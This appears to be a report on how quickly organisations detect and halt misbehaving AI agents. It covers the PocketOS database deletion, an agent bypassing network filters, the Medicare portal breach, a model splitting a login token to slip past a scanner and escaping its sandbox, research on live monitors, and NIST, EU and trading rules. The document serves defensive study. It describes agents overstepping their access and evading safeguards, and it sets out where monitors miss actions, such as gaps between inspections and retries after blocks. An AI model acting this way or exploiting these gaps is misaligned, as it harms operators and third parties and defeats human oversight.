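Those two hours include both the detection delay and the time to halt, so Meta must have noticed the problem in less than two hours. A daily check would rarely catch a problem that quickly, so probably either someone noticed the exposure during ordinary work or Meta's systems raised an alert.

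The incident would have been difficult to catch by watching the agent alone, because the agent only wrote a message and the employee made the harmful change. A monitor would have had to recognise the advice as dangerous before anyone followed it. Software that monitors access to sensitive data for sudden changes could have detected the exposure wherever the employee got the advice.

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident publicly by 25 September, so detection, halt and disclosure all happened within about five days. In the Medicare case, 97 days passed between the breach and the announcement.

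OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then, which may be why it noticed the September incident sooner. It also claims that its current systems would have detected the Medicare breach and paged staff. But the five-day figure is too coarse to show whether OpenAI met its new target of notifying staff within 30 minutes. Besides expanding its monitoring, OpenAI paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models until it could add safeguards. It also replaced live internet access with stored copies of web pages in the research environments involved in the Australian incidents.

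### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depended on. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the data and its attached backups with a single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway.

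Crane was an aggrieved customer, and he blamed his suppliers for much of what happened. By his account, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data.

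No realistic review schedule could have prevented the deletion. With hourly checks, the mean wait for the next check would have been 30 minutes, 200 times as long as the deletion took. If a monitor had recognised the command immediately and taken a minute to alert an engineer, the alert would have come 51 seconds too late. A rate limit would not have helped either, because the agent needed only one command.

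Requiring a person to approve the command before it ran could have prevented the deletion. The approval request would have had to show that the command would delete production data, because a person who saw only the volume's ID might have assumed that it belonged to the test environment. A hosting provider can offer similar protection by delaying deletion. For example, if it hid the data immediately but kept it for two days, a daily check could catch the mistake while the data was still recoverable.

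Restricted permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to recognise it as a mistake. If the token had worked only for web addresses, the provider would have refused the command. An instruction to the agent gives much weaker protection. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database even though the customer had told it not to make changes.

A recent separate backup would have limited the damage, though it would not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS's most recent backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. Backups, like checks, happen at intervals, and the average loss is half the interval. Daily backups would therefore have reduced it to 12 hours of bookings and payments, provided that the agent couldn't use its credentials to delete the backups too.

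Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS couldn't have counted on that, and its customers had to manage without their records in the meantime.

### The incidents compared by date

The table uses the earliest detection by any organisation involved. "By" means that the event happened no later than the date given.

| Incident | First harmful action | Detection | Halt | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
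| PocketOS deletion | April 2026 | Within days | None; complete after nine seconds | April 2026 |
| Meta data exposure | March 2026 | Within about two hours | After about two hours | March 2026 |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Not published | 24 September |
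| New South Wales parks service | June 2026 | 29 September | Not published | By 2 October |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 or later | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test | May 2026 | By September | By September | September |

The incidents with the shortest delays had effects that someone inside the affected organisation could see, such as missing data or files open to the wrong people. In the Medicare and New South Wales cases, the agents copied information and left the services working normally. An organisation can't rely on complaints or outages to reveal that kind of harm, so it has more to gain from regular checks.

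### Which incidents never become public

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If an agent copied files in June and nobody has found out, that case is missing, and its detection delay is already longer than that of any similar June case that has surfaced. The average delay in published cases is therefore likely to be lower than the average for all incidents. Recent months are especially unreliable, because an incident from September that takes a year to discover can't appear in an account from 2026.

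Incidents that a company stops quickly are also likely to be missing. If a control blocks an agent's attempt to delete a database, the company has no victim to notify and little reason to publicise the attempt. Leaving these cases out makes detection look slower than it is. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger, so the table can't be used to estimate a typical detection delay.

A company may also know about an incident and not report it. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. An alert for more than ten edits a day would have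 exposed the agents on a site with so little activity.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, as Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Without the outsiders' work, the public might not have been able to tell this case, which OpenAI had already detected, from one that nobody had noticed.

Voluntary reporting can disclose the more serious incidents last. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is good reason not to publicise a vulnerability before its owner can fix it, but anyone who counted only the first six reports would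 have missed the breach of a government website.

Most of the incidents in the table also come from AI developers' training and tests, where conditions differ from those of an ordinary company's refund agent. OpenAI ran the model in the Medicare case without the full safeguards of its public products, and cybersecurity tests encourage agents to attack. However, developers can search billions of runs after an incident, while a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have discovered in August what its agent did in June. Ordinary companies may therefore have milder incidents but be less likely to discover them.

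PocketOS and Meta are the exceptions in the table, and their incidents are very few compared with the number companies report anonymously. The respondents who reported incidents in the Token Security survey would represent about 270 organisations if each came from a different one.

Compulsory reporting would make the public record more complete. Australia plans to require AI companies to report hacks and to create an AI safety regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. This requirement could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, but not the 54 days before that, because OpenAI hadn't looked and so had nothing to report.

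## Monitors that inspect an agent while it works

OpenAI had to search billions of old runs to find the Medicare breach. A live monitor examines an agent's records as they arrive, while the agent is still running and can be stopped. Some AI developers already use live monitors, and recent experiments have measured how the timing of an inspection affects what it achieves.

### From a record to a decision

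The scaffold, which carries out the agent's tool calls, sends the monitor a record of each step. The monitor scores the record for signs of trouble. Depending on the score, the system may only log the result, or it may alert a person, pause the session or block the action. The system can block an action only if the monitor receives the tool call before the scaffold carries it out.

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as a ban on payments above $500. A rule takes almost no time to check, but it catches only what its author thought of. A second language model can judge whether an unfamiliar command fits the user's request, but it takes longer and costs more.

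Statistical methods are a cheaper alternative. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that turns each step into about 40 to 60 numbers representing the meaning of the output, the model's uncertainty about its words and details of the action. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. The threshold is also based on healthy runs, so the user can decide in advance how many false alarms to accept. But someone has to identify the healthy runs, and Abnormal AI's survey suggests many companies would struggle to do so.

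*The Agent Knew* (2026) tests a monitor that forecasts unauthorised actions from the agent model's internal state. The calculation takes less than 20 microseconds on an ordinary processor. However, a company that rents its model from a developer usually can't see that internal state.

### How often to inspect and how much to read

The designer of a monitor must choose how often it runs and how much of the session it reads each time. These choices are separate, since a monitor can run every few steps and still read the whole session.

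| Inspection | Delay | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action, before it runs | None for the harm, but the agent waits | One check per action | Harm spread over several acceptable actions |
| Recent steps, at intervals | Up to the interval, plus the inspection itself if the agent keeps working | A fraction of the above | A single harmful action between inspections |
| The whole session, at intervals | The same | Grows with the length of the session | Details in a long record |

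A monitor that rereads the whole session at each check has more to read each time. If an agent takes 150 steps and the monitor rereads everything so far after every five, it runs 30 times and reads 2,325 steps in total, over 15 times as many as if it had read each step once. Saving intermediate results from earlier readings reduces the work, but a long session still takes more work to judge than a single command.

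*How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often did better than monitors that saw all of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. One remedy is to have the monitor extract the relevant parts before evaluating them. In one test of detecting sabotaged code, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, though the benefit varied between settings.

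Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar problem with the software that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions. The software got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic suspects that the longer record is harder to read and lets the agent's own account influence the decision. A session monitor therefore needs a way to select the relevant parts of the record.

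### Experiments that vary the inspection interval

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, varied how often a monitor inspected a coding agent. They gave coding agents 300 real bugs to fix from open-source Python projects, and counted a bug as fixed only if the repaired code passed a set of tests. In a preliminary experiment, a monitor running GPT-5.2 inspected mini-swe-agent, a coding agent running the smaller GPT-5-mini, every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice.

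Without a monitor, the agent had fixed 145 bugs and failed on 155. It fixed 37 of those 155 when the monitor inspected it every three steps, and 22 when the monitor inspected it every 15. It still fixed at least 128 of the 145 at every inspection interval. Frequent inspection thus helped mainly on bugs the agent had failed to fix without a monitor. A second unmonitored attempt might also have fixed some of the 155, so the difference of 15 bugs between the two intervals is better evidence of the monitor's effect than either total.

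The main experiment used mini-swe-agent again and a second agent, Moatless, both now running Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also tested Cadence, a monitor that adjusts the interval between its checks.

| Inspection | Bugs fixed by mini-swe-agent | Tokens per task, mini-swe-agent | Bugs fixed by Moatless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42 million | 24.0% |
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 2.38 million | 33.0% |
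| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75 million | 30.7% |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 1.33 million | 31.0% |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03 million | 39.7% |

The choice between three, five and seven steps made almost no difference for Moatless. For mini-swe-agent, seven steps was clearly worse than five, while three was no better than five and used more tokens.

Cadence starts with an interval of five steps between checks. If the agent is doing reasonably well, Cadence gives it advice and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is in serious trouble, Cadence discards the agent's next step, makes it try again and returns to five-step intervals.

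Cadence differs from the fixed-interval monitors in its schedule and in its ability to discard a step. When Wang and colleagues gave a monitor the same ability but a fixed five-step interval, mini-swe-agent fixed 42.0% of the bugs, about the same as with Cadence. When the monitor followed Cadence's schedule but could only give advice, the agent fixed 35.0%. So most of the improvement over an ordinary five-step monitor came from stopping bad steps before they ran. The adaptive schedule mainly reduced the number of inspections, from 8.0 to 5.9 per task.

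### Why damage can outrun a parallel inspection

Cadence makes the agent wait during each inspection. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's monitor for coding agents, which starts an inspection at a fixed interval of steps while the agent keeps working. After each action, the scaffold checks whether a result has arrived and, if the monitor has found a problem, adds the monitor's advice to the agent's instructions.

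In the meantime, the agent may build on a mistake or do something irreversible. *The Agent Knew* reports that one of its agents took 8.8 seconds per turn and that a call to its monitor took 33 seconds. Suppose such a monitor starts every five turns, and the agent takes a harmful action just after an inspection begins. The agent would take four more turns before the next inspection and at least three during it. It would therefore take roughly seven further turns before the warning arrived, or fewer if its tools were slow.

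Wang and colleagues raise this objection to Wink, but their experiment doesn't measure the size of the problem. They tested a version of Wink that makes the agent wait, because the advice would have arrived at unpredictable steps in the original.

Nanda and colleagues tested the parallel version on real work at Meta for 15 days, with Wink switched on for half of the traffic. Engineers had to step in 4.2% less often per session with Wink, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. In a separate test with inspections every five steps, the monitor found misbehaviour in 15.1% of inspections when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only watched.

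These effects are much smaller than the paper's headline result, which is that agents recovered in about 90% of cases that needed one intervention. That figure has no comparison group, and according to the paper, some agents had already recovered by themselves when late advice arrived. When agents failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the advice. Security teams therefore have a reason to give the monitor control over the scaffold or the agent's credentials, so that it can stop the agent without the agent's cooperation.

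### How far the coding experiments apply to security

Both papers study agents that get stuck, misread instructions or write bad code. The monitors in these experiments succeed by helping the agent finish, often with advice from a stronger model. The share of bugs fixed is therefore weak evidence of how well they would recognise and stop harm, as a security monitor must.

Coding mistakes also tend to develop over many steps, which gives an interval monitor several chances to catch them. But the PocketOS deletion took a single command. However accurate it is, a monitor that examines every fifth step before the step runs has a one-in-five chance of examining such a command.

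Lengthening the interval after good behaviour is risky too. If all goes well, Cadence inspects steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. Suppose that at step 33 an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to send out confidential files. It then has 11 uninspected steps to follow them. A version designed for security could reset the interval whenever the agent reads material from outside the company or gains access to a new system.

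A short session can also end before the monitor first inspects it. This happened in 23 of the 284 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed. All 23 involved Moatless, which can make several tool calls in one step. It would have been better to time the inspections by counting tool calls or risky actions.

LivePlan, a monitor that uses fixed rules to decide when to ask a model for advice, helped Moatless fix 35.3% of the bugs, and the difference from Cadence was not statistically significant. It did much worse with mini-swe-agent. Moatless has 11 tools with defined functions, while mini-swe-agent works through free-form commands. A company that gives its agent a few narrow tools can probably rely more on rules.

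More direct evidence may take time, because few researchers study how agents behave over long periods. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on testing and monitoring agents, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

### Checking each risky action before it runs

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces the user's approval with an automated check. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. For every other action, a model gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, the model examines that action again with written reasoning.

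In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With only 52 examples, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

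The system tells a blocked agent why it was blocked and lets it try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user or ends the session. If the check has a 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, independent of the others, an agent that makes up to three in a row has a 43% chance of getting one through. The limit therefore protects less than suspending the agent after the first block, but it avoids interrupting users for every false alarm.

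Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that people were much worse than auto mode at stopping dangerous commands. In its test, 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's actions, and each saw one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

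The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change. But ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people have stopped reading them. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

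### OpenAI's monitor for long sessions

Checking actions individually can fail when the harm comes from their combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner blocked an attempt that contained a login token, the model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. The scanner looked for a complete token, so it did not block the pieces.

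On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that follows an agent's whole session and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work may continue. Because the monitor can stop the agent without a person, how quickly the agent stops doesn't depend on whether someone is awake. If the alarm is false, the agent stands idle until the user returns.

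Such a monitor could have had time to act in another case OpenAI describes. A model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran. A monitor that read the session every ten minutes would have checked it about six times during that hour.

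OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. Because the model doesn't behave identically in every replay, part of the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

The severity ratings are open to question too. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no damage because it timed out. A rating based on what the command could have done would probably have been higher.

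OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to the model. But it had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, so the monitor may not be the only reason. The Hugging Face case also showed that a monitor can't help with tests it doesn't cover.

### Reviewing internal agents after they have acted

Developers also monitor the agents they use for their own research and programming. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says they do this "offline", meaning after the agent has acted. One model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and employees decide whether those need a response. OpenAI's ability to pause a session goes beyond this.

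OpenAI and Anthropic test offline monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. GovAI considers the published results insufficient. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters may discard some of the flagged transcripts before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

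A high detection rate at one stage can hide a mediocre result overall. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of the attacks that reach them, only about 50% of attacks lead to a response. GovAI therefore recommends publishing the rate at each later stage, along with the share of activity that the monitors cover.

GovAI also wants developers to report the detection delay, which is the time between an attack and its detection. Company surveys don't measure this separately either. OpenAI's target of notifying staff within 30 minutes covers only the time after its monitoring has flagged a problem. A developer could insert synthetic attacks into its ordinary records at random times, including weekends, and publish how long its staff took to recognise them.

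### The costs of watching everything

A language model that examines every action can use more computing than the agent it monitors. In *The Agent Knew*, each monitor call used at least four to eight times as much computing as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much when the agent's model activated only part of its network for each word. A smaller monitor would use less computing but might miss more problems.

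The delay is just as inconvenient. If an agent that takes 5.8 seconds per turn has to wait 33 seconds for approval each time, its work takes nearly seven times as long. The same wait roughly doubles the time for an agent that takes 30 seconds per turn.

Screening actions with a quick automatic filter first reduces both the extra computing and the wait. In Anthropic's test, such a filter sent 8.5% of actions to a full check. At that rate, if a full check uses four to eight times as much computing as the agent's turn, the average extra computing falls to between 34% and 68% of the agent's own, plus what the filter uses. The average wait falls from 33 seconds to less than three. These figures combine measurements from different systems, so they give only a rough idea of the saving.

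Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite a larger improvement. Anthropic used the same approach to reduce one safety system's share of computing from 23% to about 1%. But that system screens a model's output for policy violations, which may be easier than screening a long series of actions by an agent with access to company data.

Companies can also inspect fewer points. *AgentSoV* (2026) selects a limited number of stages to measure in a group of cooperating agents, choosing those whose measurements best distinguish possible sources of a fault. Srikumar and Nguyen mention network security teams that log one in every 1,000 packets. Sampling at that rate can reveal a change in traffic, but it would almost always miss a single fraudulent payment.

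Adding human reviewers is harder than adding computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that analysts face thousands of alerts a day. The figure doesn't show how much of the burnout comes from alerts, but the earlier false-alarm calculation shows how a monitor could add to it. Anthropic's system avoids much of the human review by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. The system involves a person only when blocks accumulate.

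Monitoring can also intrude on privacy. A monitor that reads whole sessions will read customers' details and employees' messages, and stored logs are more data to protect. Srikumar and Nguyen want standard log formats to specify from the start what companies record, who can see it and how long they keep it. A monitor may not need access to the whole session. Anthropic's classifier, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of the files the agent opens.

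Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do and monitor them much less. Restrictions are often cheaper than monitoring and, as the PocketOS case showed, can prevent harm that no monitor would catch in time. But Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions protect only against failures that someone predicted. OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour, which is a good reason to monitor agents even when they are sandboxed.

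### Whether close supervision defeats the purpose of an agent

Baum and colleagues use their correspondence agent to make a more fundamental objection, that there is little point in having an agent if a person has to approve every action.

Baum and colleagues draw on older research on people who supervise automated machinery. In that research, supervisors plan the task, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look familiar. They conclude that people should put more of their effort into planning before the agent starts and learning after it finishes.

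That is a convincing argument against having a person watch every action, and the decline among Anthropic's testers supports it. It is much weaker against monitoring by software. If a program wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the agent can usually find another way, the agent keeps nearly all of its autonomy, and the user has to deal only with the cases where it can't.

Someone still has to decide what counts as an exception. A manager can give an employee fairly loose instructions because they share an understanding built through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no reliable equivalent, so they want its user to write rules in advance. A monitor can then enforce those rules.

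### Grading three agents by risk

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than agents that do low-stakes work, such as summarising meeting notes. Banerjee and Raju cite a framework that adjusts computing and the intensity of review to the risk of each task. A company might, for example, have three agents with different levels of risk: one that reads public documents, one that edits customer records and one that makes payments.

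| Agent | Before an action | During the session | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public documents | Rules restrict it to approved websites and a maximum rate | A model reads the session once an hour | Read a few sessions each month |
| Edits customer records | A quick filter checks every edit and sends suspicious ones to a full check | A model reads the session after every ten edits and can pause it | Review a sample of edits each day |
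| Makes payments | A model fully checks every payment | A rule suspends payments at a daily total | Approve every payment above a set amount |

Suppose each of the three agents takes 163 actions an hour around the clock, or about 11,700 a day in total. The second agent makes 40 edits an hour, and the third makes two payments an hour. The hourly readings require 24 model calls a day, and the readings after every ten edits require 96. If the quick filter flags 8.5% of the 960 daily edits, that adds 82 full checks, and the payments add 48. The company needs 250 of these calls a day, about 2% of the number needed to check every action. The saving in money would be smaller, because reading a session costs more than checking one action.

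The delays are tolerable as well. A 33-second check matters little for an agent that makes a payment every half hour. The second agent makes an edit every 90 seconds on average, so an inspection that runs in parallel will usually finish before the next edit. About ten bad edits could accumulate before an inspection, and the company can reverse them if its database keeps earlier versions. A rule should also limit the rate of edits to keep a sudden burst from outpacing the monitor.

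At the error rate in Anthropic's test, the checks before edits and payments would block about four harmless actions a day. The agent could retry most blocked edits without help, but a person should look at any blocked payment.

An agent's grade should depend on what it can reach, because its assigned job can be misleading. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was only supposed to answer questions from published statistics. The company's first agent belongs in the lowest grade only while it holds no credentials and something outside the agent enforces the list of approved websites.

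Connections between agents matter for the same reason. If the first agent's summaries go to the agent that makes payments, a false invoice on a public website could lead to a real transfer. The payment check should then compare each request with the company's own orders, because the person who planted the invoice can't edit them.

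## What laws and standards say about how often to look

A company that grades its agents by risk still has to decide how often to examine each one. The main US security guidance and the EU AI Act both call for monitoring, but neither sets a frequency for examining an agent's activity, such as once a day, or a maximum delay, such as an alert within five seconds. Rules on automated trading are much more specific, because regulators wrote them for software that acts faster than people can follow.

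### "Continuous" in NIST's guidance

In the usual US definition, continuous monitoring means maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities and threats. The definition comes from *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), a guide for federal agencies also known as NIST Special Publication 800-137. According to a note in NIST's glossary, "continuous" means assessing controls and risks "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions". A weekly or even quarterly check can therefore qualify if it comes soon enough for the decisions that depend on it.

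The definition also concerns security controls and risks, which differ from an agent's actions. For example, a control might be a rule that an agent can't open payroll files. Staff who check every month that the rule is switched on are monitoring that control, even if they never read what the agent did between checks.

NIST's catalogue of security controls takes the same approach. Its entry on continuous monitoring, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, adds that different types of controls may need different monitoring frequencies. Another NIST glossary entry, *continuous monitoring*, collects several definitions, none of which gives an interval. One mentions automated tools that track people suspected of misusing a system, which is closer to live monitoring.

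The definition is flexible, but it still rules out some intervals. If each hour of undetected harm from an agent that issues refunds costs $100,000, a weekly check can't support a decision about whether to let it continue. The earlier cost calculation gave a best interval of one hour. But each organisation judges for itself what is sufficient, so one company could check its agent hourly, another could check an identical agent monthly, and both could claim to monitor continuously.

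### NIST's work on AI monitoring in 2026

NIST has not settled on an interval for AI either. Rao and colleagues list how often to check AI systems as one of their open questions, drawing on workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked whether checks should follow a timetable, respond to events, or both. They also wanted baselines of normal performance and thresholds for how far a system may deviate before someone must act. Without those, it is hard to say what more frequent checks should look for.

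Guidance on agents is at an early stage. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of controls to particular kinds of systems. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, and its only outline was for predictive AI. The title follows a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

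On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave more direct advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, validating the monitors, shutting down undesired activity and verifying containment before agents resume work. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

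None of the ten headings sets a time. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should hold drills and have mechanisms to "rapidly" block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. A company could read "rapidly" as one minute or one working day, which makes it harder to check than OpenAI's own 30-minute targets.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's restrictions. According to the National Law Review, actions that result from hidden instructions planted by an attacker count as instructed. If a false invoice on a website tricked an agent into making a payment, that would therefore not be a control incident. A company that monitored only for control incidents would miss such a payment, even though the loss would look the same in its accounts as one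 caused by a control incident.

The advice may also omit a useful source of evidence. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, notes that one practice covers monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not identity, meaning the accounts and credentials in use. Parnes co-founded a security company and may benefit from wider monitoring, but the omission matters to an organisation under attack from an outside agent, because unusual use of its credentials may be one of the few signs of the attack it can see.

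Two other NIST publications focus more on events and permissions than on timetables. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes design tenets from October that call for temporary, revocable access, a record of actions that the agent can't alter, and human involvement when the stakes rise. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. A report on a May workshop, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, calls for recording an agent's reasoning, because conventional network and identity monitoring may miss unauthorised actions. NIST plans further recommendations on agents and monitoring, so a more specific standard may follow.

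### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding on private companies, unlike NIST's guidance. Six of its articles deal with monitoring. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that selects job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Timing |
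|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Over the system's lifetime; no interval for reading the logs |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | While the system is in use; no interval for checks |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | No monitoring interval; logs for at least six months |
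| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale | Throughout the system's lifetime; no interval |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Usually within 15 days of awareness, with shorter limits for the gravest cases |

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a provider that wrote "review the log every day" would give its customers a daily duty. But a provider has a commercial reason not to require frequent checks, which make its product more expensive to use.

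The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short when detection is slow. The agent that accessed fire statistics in New South Wales went undetected for up to 120 days, so six months of logs would have been enough to investigate it, but they might not be enough for a breach that nobody noticed for 11 months. A deployer that kept logs for only six months and read them once a year would lose half of each year's records before anyone read them.

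Article 73 sets reporting deadlines, but they start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. The limit falls to ten days if someone may have died because of the system, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Suppose an AI recruitment agent starts rejecting every applicant over 50 on 1 March 2028. The employer reads the agent's log monthly, as the instructions recommend, and discovers the problem on 31 March. The employer must then suspend the system and inform the provider immediately. If the discrimination counts as a serious incident, the provider may have until 15 April to report it. The authorities could learn of the problem 45 days after it began without anyone missing a deadline. Thirty of those days pass before the employer reads the log, and the Act sets no limit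 on the time between readings.

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 depend on the same classification, so in practice they won't apply until those dates either. Even then, many ordinary business agents won't be covered. For example, a shop's refund agent isn't normally a high-risk system, even if it can issue many refunds between checks.

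### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial regulators had to deal with fast automated errors much earlier. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, the company installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated this function, so certain orders switched it on again. The function no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more of the smaller ones.

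The server received 212 customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute the error lasted.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of Knight's staff. Trading began at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to investigate. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

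Senior staff noticed large holdings building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so users had to remember them. The holdings were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders.

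Most of the 45 minutes was therefore time to halt. Knight had no procedure for stopping SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight would have lost much less money if it had disconnected the program before looking for the cause.

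### Timing rules for automated trading

The SEC already had a rule on these risks, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which dates from 2010 and which brokers had to start complying with in July 2011. It requires controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders with the wrong price or size. The rule sets no deadline for noticing a mistake, because the controls have to work before an order reaches the market.

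The rule does require brokers to review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify compliance every year. In its reviews, Knight had largely checked whether its existing controls worked and had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A company reviewing its agent monitors could easily make the same mistake by testing every installed monitor and overlooking an agent that none of them covers.

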